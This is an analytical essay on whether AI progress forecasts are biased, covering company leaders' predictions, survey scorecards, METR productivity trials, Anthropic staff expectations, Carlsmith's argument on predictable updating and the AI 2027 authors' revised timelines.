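In March 2025 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and essentially all of it in a year. Seven months later, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded that the claim wasn't true even if read charitably as being about Anthropic alone. *2025 in AI predictions* also marks it as false, but adds "in the relevant sense", because the number of lines AI writes is a poor measure of how much of the work it does. Under Todd's rule, the prediction should have come true some time before the autumn of 2026. A company head who is a year early about a change this large is exaggerating somewhat, but is still more useful to listen to than someone who expected it in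 the 2030s.

The rule may not work for longer forecasts, though. If predictions take up to three times as long to come true as leaders say, a six-month prediction is at most a year late, but a ten-year prediction could be twenty years late. The most important forecasts by company leaders fall between these two lengths. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Amodei as expecting AI that is better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, and Altman as expecting artificial general intelligence before the end of Donald Trump's presidency.

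### What 421 enthusiasts expected of 2025

Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, which explains AI to a general audience, asked 421 people to forecast the rest of the year, and Epoch AI analyzed the results. Most respondents had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that this would end extremely badly. If enthusiasm about the speed of AI leads people to exaggerate, this group's forecasts should show it.

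| Question | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is a human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
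| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

AI Digest's respondents forecast the benchmarks well. They were nearly exact on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, somewhat high on one of the others and low on two. Their accuracy on FrontierMath is striking because Todd, who made his forecast eight months later and had an extra year of progress to allow for, predicted only 32% for the end of 2026, and he was more optimistic than most of the expert panel. This comparison makes the respondents look slightly better than they were, because OpenAI announced o3, a model that scored about 24%, while the survey was open. Those who answered before the announcement gave forecasts that were too low.

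The respondents expected only about half of the revenue that the companies earned, even though revenue should be the easiest thing for an enthusiast to exaggerate. Their forecasts were low partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure. Epoch AI estimates that the true figure at the end of 2024 was $6.4 billion. But many respondents seem to have assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, and even tripling $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion.

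They exaggerated most clearly when predicting public opinion, expecting about three times as many Americans to name technology as the country's biggest problem as actually did. This fits the complaint that technologists overestimate how much their technology matters to everyone else, but the percentages are so small that many forecasters may just have picked a round number.

The survey also produced some evidence about the companies' motives. Many respondents expected AI companies to avoid reporting high cybersecurity scores, which would suggest that their models could carry out attacks and would invite scrutiny. That was one reason they underestimated scores on Cybench. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to "high", which it did. These results are consistent with honest reporting, but also with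 companies emphasizing danger because it helps sales.

Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 made higher benchmark forecasts than the others. Their forecasts were slightly less accurate, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Overconfidence is a different fault

Some respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the right answer. The right answer fell within 87% of the ranges for SWE-bench Verified, but only 58% of those for revenue and about 77% across all seven questions. Respondents were therefore slightly overconfident on average and badly overconfident about revenue. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini collected forecasts about AI from readers of his website and found that the readers were overconfident too.

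An overconfident forecaster gives ranges that are too narrow, but the actual result can fall above or below them, so overconfidence alone isn't evidence of hype. On revenue, most of the forecasters whose ranges missed the actual figure had presumably expected too little.

### A forecast that expired within three weeks

The expert panel's forecasts also test whether knowledgeable people overestimate AI progress. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the panel forecast METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate, a stricter standard than 50% that gives shorter times. The longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3.

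On May 8, with the survey still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. This already exceeded the public's forecast for December. The experts' median forecast was only 10% higher than the new result, with nearly eight months to go. Todd had forecast six hours, and in October he thought this was on track.

The panel's longer forecasts are even harder to reconcile with a tendency to hype. The median expert expected an eight-hour horizon in 2030. Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 takes about 1.2 doublings, as does going from 3.4 to 8, yet experts expected the first increase to take eight months and the second over three years. They may have good reasons to expect such a slowdown, and the two medians may belong to different people, but someone prone to hype would be unlikely to predict one. Superforecasters expected eight hours in 2028, earlier than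 the experts, so they are not always the more cautious group.

### Developers who only felt faster

METR also ran an experiment in early 2025 that did find too much enthusiasm. It recruited 16 experienced programmers who had worked for years on large open-source software projects. They listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it. The range of uncertainty was wide, from 2% to 39% longer. After finishing, they still believed that AI had cut their time by about 20%.

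This is stronger evidence of a bias than anything on the scorecards, because METR measured both what the programmers believed and what was true, and they still held the belief after months of experience. But greed can't explain it, because the programmers had no AI company to promote and outsiders were even further off. Economists predicted a time saving of 39% and machine learning researchers predicted 38%. Perhaps waiting for a machine to write code feels easier than writing it, and people mistake less effort for less time.

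The slowdown did not last. METR began a second experiment later in 2025, with newer tools. Programmers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, though both estimates were uncertain enough that there may have been no saving. METR thought these figures probably understated the benefit, because many programmers had become unwilling to do certain tasks without AI and kept them out of the experiment. So the enthusiasts of early 2025 were wrong about how AI was affecting their own work, but roughly right about how the tools would develop. By late 2026, the first trial was too old to prove that AI slows programmers down.

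### Does the error grow with the stake?

Among Todd's groups, the people with the least to gain made the largest errors. Company leaders, who have the most money at stake, gave the earliest dates, AI experts gave later ones, and superforecasters and the public gave the latest. That order fits the charge of hype, but if money were the main thing distorting these forecasts, people with none at stake should have been about right.

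An accuser could reply that everyone is too cautious about fast change, and that financial interest pushes company leaders in the other direction. This may well be true, but it would mean that the financial interest made their forecasts more accurate, whereas an accusation of bias usually implies that it made them less accurate.

There is much less evidence about whether leaders are more optimistic in public than in private. One example comes from METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), a review of an Anthropic risk report. Anthropic had asked 16 of its staff whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. One never gave a direct answer, and the other 15 apparently thought it less likely than not. Their answers sound much more sober than Amodei's public statements.

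However, a risk report gives a company the opposite incentive from a sales pitch. If a model can't do a researcher's job, the company can argue that the model poses little risk of automating research, as Anthropic did. So the sober answers may be no more sincere than the excited ones. They also came from different people answering a different question. A proper test would compare what an executive says on stage with what the same executive tells investors in documents the investors can sue over, or with the executive's sealed probabilities, which a third party would open and score later.

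### Knowledge, targets and selection

Company leaders may give earlier dates because they see models months before the public does and know how much computing power they have ordered. This knowledge would explain why their errors were smaller than other people's, but not why Amodei's prediction about code failed even at his own company.

Some of these statements may also be targets. When Altman said that agents would join the workforce in 2025, his own company was trying to make that happen. Managers often set deadlines that their staff will only sometimes meet, because people get less done when a deadline is comfortable. If this explains their missed forecasts, leaders should predict their own products too early, but not things outside their control, such as a competitor's model or a new law. Musk's prediction is harder to excuse this way, because it was about AI in general.

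Selection is the rival explanation that accusers most often overlook. People who think AI will change everything are more likely to work for an AI company. Suppose that engineers' guesses of when a milestone will arrive follow a bell curve centered on the right year, with a standard deviation of four years, and that only the tenth with the earliest guesses join AI companies. On average, the new employees will expect the milestone about seven years too early, even though neither pay nor the job has influenced their guesses.

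Selection matters as much as bias to someone deciding how far to trust AI company staff, because their average is seven years off in either case. The distinction does affect the accusation of bias, because if selection is the cause, the staff held these beliefs before they had any shares and would keep them if the shares became worthless.

### The expectations gap at Anthropic

For *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's staff and the American public many of the same questions. Among responding staff, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. These gaps do not by themselves measure hype inside an AI company.

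Park (2026), in *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, a Korean summary of the research, reports that in August 2026 the polling company Morning Consult questioned 10,980 adults from an online panel, and Anthropic polled 1,334 employees from all departments. Between 12% and 21% of the public answered "don't know" on each question, and the researchers left these answers out. The staff had no such option, though they could skip questions. Counting the undecided would lower the public's 39% to between 31% and 34%.

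The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do and disagreed mostly about how quickly it would improve. This counts against one simple version of the hype charge, that employees are too taken with their product to see its present limits. It also makes private knowledge of current models a less likely explanation for the disagreement. But staff who have watched several generations of models arrive may have learned something about the pace of improvement that a description of the latest model doesn't convey.

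The gap between 91% and 39% also exaggerates the disagreement, because these figures are shares of people rather than probabilities. An employee who thinks a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 is barely more likely than not counts the same as one who is certain of it. Suppose the average employee gives it a 70% chance and the average member of the public 46%, with a standard deviation of 15 points within each group. About 91% of employees and 39% of the public would then think it more likely than not, so a 24-point difference in average probability would produce a 52-point gap.

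The gap also doesn't show who is mistaken. If AI is capable of such a discovery by the end of 2030, most of the public will have underestimated the pace of progress, as they did on Todd's scorecard; otherwise, most of the staff will have overestimated it. The public's expectations have already moved a little toward the staff's. In September, 44% of a new Morning Consult sample of 7,613 adults expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030.

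Anthropic staff also reported larger time savings than the public did. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of the staff and 26% of US adults said it lets them finish a task in a quarter of the usual time or less. METR's first trial is a reason to distrust such impressions, because its programmers thought tasks took 80% of the usual time when they really took 119%, about one and a half times as long as they believed. If Anthropic's staff were equally wrong, a task that seems to take a quarter of the usual time would really take about 37% of it, which is still a very large saving.

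Some evidence doesn't depend on impressions. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that the same employees produced more after they adopted new AI tools, and that by August AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. This is the company's own research, and more code isn't necessarily better. But it suggests that Anthropic's staff experience AI in a way few other workers do, which could raise their expectations regardless of any shares they own.

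Employees who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about as strong as among the public. If the staff were trying to make AI sound appealing, they might have denied that it will put people out of work.

None of this separates the effects of selection, experience and money, because nobody asked the staff what they believed before they joined. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026) reports an estimate by the investor Paul Kedrosky that the median employee has been at Anthropic for about nine months. If that is right, many of those who answered had not been there long enough for the job to change their views much, which makes selection more plausible. Anthropic could find out by asking everyone it offers a job the same questions, then asking them again a year later. High expectations before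 the first day of work would be evidence of selection. If expectations rose only afterward, the company could compare its employees with people who turned down the offer and used the same tools elsewhere. A rise among employees alone would be the first good evidence that their shares were responsible.

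## Do skeptics revise in a predictable direction?

Scoring forecasts can reveal a bias only after the outcomes are known, but revisions may reveal one sooner. In 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith described a pattern he expected to see again. A company releases a better AI system, people try it, and many who had dismissed the risk of an AI catastrophe become much more worried. Their reaction makes sense if the system is better than they expected. But if they already knew AI would keep improving, they should have been more worried before the release.

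This charge can be true of skeptics even if they expect fast progress, so their ordinary short-run forecasts in the 2022 tournament don't refute it. Carlsmith thinks people can expect powerful AI and still not react to the prospect until they see it. His examples are mostly about himself. He once agreed with a friend that many intelligent agents would soon be living in computer simulations. Some months later, researchers put 25 AI characters in a simulated town, and after the characters organized a Valentine's Day party, Carlsmith began to take more seriously the idea that he was living in a simulation too. He had fully expected research of this kind, so it should hardly have changed his mind.

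He made a similar mistake in his forecasts. In 2021 he put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that anyone would have built AI capable of causing one by then at 65%. Dividing the first number by the second gives about 8%, which implied that if such AI were built, he would be about 92% sure that humanity would be all right. He soon realized that he would be far more frightened than that, and more than doubled the 5%. This is one person's account of one revision, so it can't show that skeptics in general do the same.

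### What 1% today implies about later

Under the martingale property, a rational person's probability today equals the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely they are to hold each one. A skeptic who is at 1% today but expects to be at 5% on average next year already has a reason to be at 5%.

The rule limits how likely a large increase can be. Let q be the chance that someone now at 1% will ever reach 10%. Imagine following this person until they first reach 10%, and stopping there. With probability q, the last number we record is at least 10%. Otherwise it is at least 0%. The average of these last numbers has to equal 1%, so

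1% ≥ q × 10% + (1 − q) × 0%, which gives q ≤ 10%.

Someone who gives an event probability p should see at most a p/t chance of ever raising it to a higher probability t. So nobody should think it more likely than not that their probability will one day double. The limit also applies to the most pessimistic people, since someone 99% sure of catastrophe gives survival a 1% chance and should see at most a 10% chance of ever raising that to 10%.

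Very low probabilities are therefore hard to hold consistently. A person who gives AI catastrophe a one in a million chance should expect at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever raising that estimate to 1%. If an impressive new model is enough to raise it that far, they should have considered such a model nearly impossible beforehand. Carlsmith also imagines someone who stays below 0.1% because no leading scientific journal has published the case for AI risk. If such a paper has a 10% chance of appearing, and would raise this person's estimate to more than 1%, their current estimate should be above 10% × 1% = 0.1%.

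Carlsmith warns against applying this too strictly to numbers people make up on the spot. If you ask someone how likely a potato is to become the next president, they may say one in 10^50 and then one in 10^40. That ten-billionfold increase shows only that people have no feel for such numbers.

### An 80% chance of becoming more worried

As Demski's point about size and direction implies, a person can obey the martingale property and still know which way they will probably revise. Carlsmith's example is about GPT-6, then a distant prospect. Someone gives an 80% chance that it will be "scary smart". If it is, they will put the probability of catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Their probability today should be

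0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%.

This person knows there is an 80% chance that they will become more worried. But their worry would rise by only 8 points in that case, compared with a fall of 32 points otherwise. Their average revision is 0.8 × 8 − 0.2 × 32 = 0, so they have no reason to adjust their forecast in advance.

The mistake Carlsmith has in mind begins when the person imagines the smart GPT-6 from a distance and doesn't find it very alarming. They guess that they would then be at 20%, so their probability today is 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 10% = 18%. When the model arrives and it is as smart as they expected, they jump to 50% anyway. Someone could make money from this inconsistency. At 20%, a ticket that pays $100 in the event of catastrophe is worth $20, so the person would happily agree now to sell one for $30 if GPT-6 turns out to be scary. By the time they have to hand it over, they think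 it is worth $50. (Collecting on the ticket would be difficult.)

This example assumes that the later judgment is the better one, which isn't always true. A person who is afraid of flying knows that a crash will seem much more likely once they are on the plane, but has no reason to raise their estimate at home. Similarly, a skeptic might expect a talking machine to frighten them and think the fear unreasonable. Carlsmith generally trusts his later self about AI because that self will know more, but other people may not trust theirs. If skeptics predictably become more worried, something is wrong with their forecasts, but the revisions alone don't show whether the early forecasts were too low or the later ones are too high.

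He also thinks that people who discover they were wrong should say "oops" and change the number. A skeptic who jumps from 0.1% to 10% has broken the rule, but the 0.1% may have been the only mistake, in which case keeping the new number low to stay consistent would prolong the error.

### A river with a sign

Even a rational skeptic may expect to become more worried for a while. In an example Carlsmith credits to Katja Grace, you are in a boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, a sign after the first mile will say so. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill you, so your chance of dying is 0.8 × 10% = 8%. You will most likely see no sign, and your estimate will rise to 10%. Then the waterfall will most likely be small, and you will live.

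A skeptic who thinks advanced AI is likely to arrive, and likely to be harmless, is in the same position. Each year without a slowdown, like each stretch of river without a sign, should make this person slightly more worried. But the increase is limited, and passing the place where the sign would have been does not justify a jump to 50%.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has recorded forecasts of this kind. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), panelists estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, first assuming slow AI progress up to 2030 and then assuming rapid progress. The median expert gave a catastrophe by 2050 a 1% chance in the slow case and 5% in the rapid one, and gave one by 2100 a 2% and 10% chance, respectively. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), also from the institute, gives the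 experts' overall figure for 2050 as 2%.

If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, these numbers would imply a 25% chance of rapid progress, because 0.25 × 5% + 0.75 × 1% = 2%. The forecasts for 2030 (0.08% if progress is slow, 1% if it is rapid, and 0.3% overall) imply about 24%. These estimates are approximate, since progress could also be moderate and a group's median forecasts need not combine the way one person's probabilities should. But they suggest that the experts are fairly consistent and will most likely revise their forecasts down slightly.

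Experts' conditional forecasts also provide a test of Carlsmith's charge. The experts have said in advance that if they see rapid progress by 2030, their estimate should then be about 5%. If their estimate is 20% instead, they will need to point to some other bad news or admit that they hadn't really imagined what rapid progress would be like.

### A forecast that goes down twelve times in a row

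Some people go further than Carlsmith and treat any steady drift as a sign of bad reasoning. Yudkowsky once wrote on Facebook that being a slightly better reasoner than other people means spending a lifetime watching them slowly move, in predictable directions, to where you were six years earlier. Gregory Lewis disagrees in *Rational predictions often update predictably* (2022). He argues that a predictable direction is no sign of irrationality if rare large moves one way balance frequent small moves the other way, and that forecasts usually behave like this. This is consistent with Carlsmith, who wrote later and acknowledged a debt to Lewis on this point.

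The clearest case is a question about whether something that could happen at any time, such as the death of a head of state, will happen by a certain date. If the chance is 2% each month and the deadline is 12 months away, the chance that it happens in time is 1 − 0.98¹² = 21.5%. After a month in which nothing happens, 11 months remain, and the forecast should fall to 1 − 0.98¹¹ = 19.9%. If nothing continues to happen, it should fall to 18.3% the next month, then 16.6%, and reach zero at the deadline.

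In the first month, the forecast has a 98% chance of falling 1.6 percentage points and a 2% chance of rising 78.5 points to 100%. Weighted by their probabilities, the fall and the rise are each about 1.57 points, so the average revision is zero. There is a 78.5% chance that the event does not happen in the 12 months, in which case a rational forecaster revises downward 12 times in a row. A forecaster who went straight to zero to avoid this would be wrong about one time in five.

 

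The next revision to a forecast can have a likely direction even without a deadline. In January 2022, about three months before the French presidential election, forecasters on Metaculus gave Emmanuel Macron about a 60% chance of winning. Lewis points out that a forecaster with this estimate should expect the next piece of news to favor Macron, because eventual winners usually look like winners beforehand. Good news might raise the forecast to 63%, and bad news, being more surprising, might lower it to 54%. If good news is twice as likely as bad, the average revision is again zero.

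This argument doesn't help skeptics who become steadily more worried. By Lewis's reasoning, someone who thinks a catastrophe unlikely should mostly expect reassuring news and gradually lower their estimate. If their estimate instead keeps rising from 1%, that needs an explanation, which might be real surprises or a missing sign on the river.

### Patterns that would count against a forecaster

An accuser needs to look at both the size and direction of revisions over many unrelated questions, and decide beforehand which answer to each question means greater change. If a skeptic's revisions typically vary by about 10 points and have no predictable direction, their average over 100 questions will usually fall within 2 points of zero. An average of 4 points toward greater change would be good evidence that the skeptic's first forecasts assumed too little change.

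Forecasters who merely update too slowly can pass this test. Suppose someone gives 60% to each of 100 events, and 60 of them happen. Midway, news arrives that should raise half the forecasts to 80% and lower the other half to 40%. The forecaster moves only half as far, to 70% and 50%. The average revision is zero, but 80% of the events now at 70% will happen, and only 40% of those now at 50% will. Lewis says that when forecasters update sluggishly, their first forecasts are well calibrated and their later ones become more and more underconfident. He guesses that weak forecasters more often overreact to recent news.

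Both tests require long records, and some exist for forecasting platforms as a whole. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms. In that analysis, forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some important areas. No individual AI skeptic has a comparable record.

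Concerned people sometimes defend their position by saying that everyone else keeps moving toward it. Lewis shows why this isn't enough. Suppose the crowd correctly says 90% on ten questions, and an overconfident person says 99%. Nine of the events happen, and on those nine the crowd moves toward the overconfident person, who seems to have been ahead of it. But this person's Brier score is 0.098, worse than the crowd's 0.090.

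### The expert panel's nine months

In the summer of 2025, and again in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the same members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. They answered on the Technological Richter Scale, a ten-level ranking devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is one of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Each panelist divided 100% probability among the levels, which gives an average expected level.

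| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The first two rows cover the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times. A rise of 0.20 would result if one expert in five moved up one level and the rest kept their first answer. In fact, 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one level. The superforecasters' most common answer changed from technology of the decade to technology of the century.

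Superforecasters expected less from AI than experts did, then raised their forecasts about twice as much, which closed roughly half the gap. This seems to support Carlsmith, but the public had expected the least and hardly moved. If an accuser attributes the superforecasters' large revision to earlier complacency and the public's small one to continuing complacency, the accusation can again explain any result.

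The large number of panelists doesn't help much, because they all lived through the same nine months. Suppose fast and slow progress were equally likely in the summer of 2025, and that fast progress would justify raising a forecast by 0.3 and slow progress would justify lowering it by 0.3. The expected revision was then zero. If progress turned out to be fast, all 264 panelists should have raised their forecasts by 0.3, and a critic would see the whole panel move in one direction even though nobody had made a mistake. A panel that had ignored obvious signs of fast progress could have produced the same table.

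Panelists' forecasts of METR's time horizon in the same spring survey were still too low, which gives some independent support for slow updating, but this result comes from the same period of fast progress. Repeating the question would help more, because a rational panel should sometimes be disappointed, and its average revision should shrink toward zero over the years. The institute's next two surveys covered AI's risks and, in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, its benefits.

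Metaculus has collected forecasts of artificial general intelligence for longer. At the end of October 2022, its users' median date was 2028 for a weak version and 2040 for a stronger one. Years of daily medians are less data than they appear, because they concern only a couple of closely related questions and the people answering change. For example, Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) is a smaller question about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics problems with a million-dollar prize for each. The median date was December 2033 when 14 people had answered and December 2035 when 17 had. Three newcomers with late dates could have caused the whole change without anyone revising a forecast.

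### Dwarkesh Patel changes his mind

A revision is easier to judge when the person says what caused it, as Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, did on November 13 in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026). He writes that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. His forecast is about when AI will become powerful, not whether it will be catastrophic, so it bears only on the part of Carlsmith's charge about foreseeable progress.

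Patel calls AI's advances in mathematics "a really important update". By his account, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023. They won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, began to solve open research problems in early 2026, and solved a Millennium Prize Problem in 88 hours that autumn. He argues that AI research is even better suited to this kind of ability, because companies mainly want methods that work and have little need for new theory. He also cites METR, which spent three months at Anthropic and concluded that progress there on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI.

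Patel's earlier views are partly on record. In July 2025 he told the Limitless Podcast there was a 60% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2040. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says he had spent a year and a half arguing that models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. About two years before the essay, he also asked Anthropic's chief executive why models that knew so much weren't connecting ideas to make discoveries. He had therefore publicly named a missing ability and revised his forecast after it appeared, as someone who responds to evidence should.

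It is harder to say whether he should have expected it. He didn't state his probabilities, but if we invent some, the martingale limit gives a rough answer. If his estimate for superintelligence by 2030 rose from 15% to 60%, he should have given at most a 25% chance (15/60) to news that would raise it that much. If he had thought the mathematical results were as likely as not, his starting estimate should have been at least 30%.

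Other forecasters had considered such results fairly unlikely. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the panel's median expert gave a 20.4% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030, and the median superforecaster gave 20.5%. These figures understate the panelists' confidence in AI's ability, because the question required the prize committee's recognition, which takes at least two years. On Metaculus, *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) stood at 38% in about November 2025, with 230 forecasters.

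Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who helps to run the panel, gave 40% for 2030. The biggest influence on him was a remark in early 2025 by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Mayland thought other panelists might not have seen it. So at least one careful person used public information that pointed toward an early result. But company leaders make many predictions, and it is easy to pick out the leader who was right after the event.

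To show that Patel should have foreseen the results, a critic would have to describe a method that was available at the end of 2025, such as extending the trend in mathematics scores, and show that it predicted the results. The critic would also have to test the method on subjects whose outcomes people remember less well, such as robotics or drug discovery. If it beat most forecasters there too, those forecasters were neglecting information they had. If it worked only for mathematics, Patel probably had good reason to be surprised.

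It would also help to know whether he revised in the same way more often than skeptics or concerned people did. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, gives a similar reason for a narrower change of mind in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). In 2025 he had doubted that language models could compete with the best human forecasters, partly because they seemed poor at producing new insights, and he dropped that objection once they were solving important open problems. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, was already concerned about AI and reports shortening his timelines "again". When people on both sides move the same way in the same month, the news explains the shift more naturally than a bias peculiar to one side. Not everyone moved, however, and *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes many skeptics as well as many revisions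 that followed METR's findings.

The researcher Ege Erdil's forecasts allow an unusually good test. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), published on November 27, Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His opponent, Daniel Kokotajlo, gives more than 50%. Erdil also expects that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and fold laundry with a robot at roughly human speed. If he considers these abilities 80% likely, seeing them should raise his 20% to no more than 25%. A jump to 60% on that news alone would fit the pattern Carlsmith described.

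## Do the concerned keep postponing the date? The revisions of the AI 2027 authors

In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, Kokotajlo and his co-authors described AI companies fully automating programming and then reaching superintelligence during 2027. By the end of 2025 they were giving later dates, and critics began to compare them to doomsday prophets who choose a new date when the old one passes.

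*Doomer-Described Artificial SuperIntelligence is an Anti-Science Pseudo-Religion*, an essay in the newsletter Internet of Bugs, is a typical example. The writer argues that no evidence affects the doomers' predictions and that, however wrong these are, "they just move the timeline and insist that they're still correct". As support, the writer quotes Kokotajlo, who said in November 2025 that the group had expected AI later than 2027 when they published, and now expected it a bit later still.

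If the accusation is right, we should expect the authors to move their dates only later, to have no evidence for doing so, and to leave their near-term predictions unchecked, because those could embarrass them soonest. Forecasters who learn from events would sometimes move their dates earlier, explain why, and publish the predictions they got wrong.

A later date alone is weak evidence of bias, because an honest forecaster's date also moves later as years pass without AI. Suppose someone thinks AI has a 20% chance of arriving in any given year. The chance that it still hasn't arrived after three years is 0.8³ = 51%, so their median date, by which they think AI is as likely as not to have arrived, is a little over three years away. If a year passes without AI and they still think the yearly chance is 20%, the median is again a little over three years away, so the date has moved a year later.

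### The flood of December 21, 1954

The comparison with failed prophets gets much of its force from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They and several paid observers had joined a group around Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area housewife. Martin believed that aliens had warned her of a flood on December 21, 1954, and would rescue her followers in flying saucers. By the psychologists' account, when neither the flood nor the saucers came, Martin received a message that her group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. Members who had avoided publicity then began seeking converts. The book helped launch the theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people find conflicting beliefs uncomfortable and will try hard to explain the conflict away.

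In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, Kelly (2025) checked this account against newly unsealed archives and found it largely false. The group had been seeking converts well before the predicted flood. One leading member, a doctor, lost his job at a university health center after trying to convert student patients. After the flood failed to come, Martin recanted and the group dissolved. The psychologists had also interfered with the group, for example by inventing psychic messages, and Riecken later admitted that he had "precipitated" the climactic events.

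Kelly lists four later studies, of Pentecostals, a Baha'i group and Jehovah's Witnesses, in which failed predictions did not produce the expected fervor and mostly weakened the groups or their recruiting. But in influential reviews, Melton (1985) and Dawson (1999) concluded that religious groups often survive such failures. Kelly replies that surviving groups are easier to find than defunct ones, and that two of Melton's five examples had collapsed immediately. *Did Leon Festinger commit some sort of research fraud?* (2025) quotes a report in The Debrief that not everyone thinks Kelly has overturned the older research. Even so, an accuser can't treat it as established that people believe their predictions more strongly after they fail.

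The comparison would fit the AI forecasters poorly even if Festinger had been right. Martin's followers had to explain a date that had already passed, whereas 2027 has not started. The authors changed their dates in advance, as forecasters should when progress is slower than expected. Kelly's point about survivors also applies to AI, because people who stop expecting advanced AI soon are likely to stop publishing dates.

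### The dates, person by person

A fair comparison of dates must use the same person, the same milestone and the same kind of number each time. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (January 2026) criticizes five news stories about the authors' supposed delay, including one in The Guardian headlined "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". Several of the stories compared a new median with the scenario's 2027, which had been the authors' mode, the single year they thought most likely. Eli Lifland gave a similar account on a podcast, in AXRP's *50* (2026), saying that they had tried to depict what seemed most likely and that one could debate whether this meant the median or the mode.

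The most likely year and the median year can be years apart. Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 17% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, with the rest spread over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the cumulative probability first passes 50%. If the median then moves to 2030, the forecast has slipped by one year, but a newspaper comparing 2030 with 2027 would report a delay of three years.

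The authors forecast several milestones. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. An "Automated Coder" is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. A "superhuman AI researcher" is AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than have the world's best human research team without AI.

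| Forecaster and milestone | Median date, with the month of each forecast |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, AGI | 2028 (April 2025); end of 2029 (August); 2030 (November); December 2030 (January 2026); about mid-2029 (April) |
| Lifland, AGI | 2031 (April 2025); 2033 (July); 2035 (November); January 2035 (January 2026); about mid-2033 (April) |
| Kokotajlo, Automated Coder | late 2029 (about January 2026); mid-2028 (April); November 2027 (August) |
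| Lifland, Automated Coder | early 2032 (about January 2026); mid-2030 (April); January 2030 (August) |
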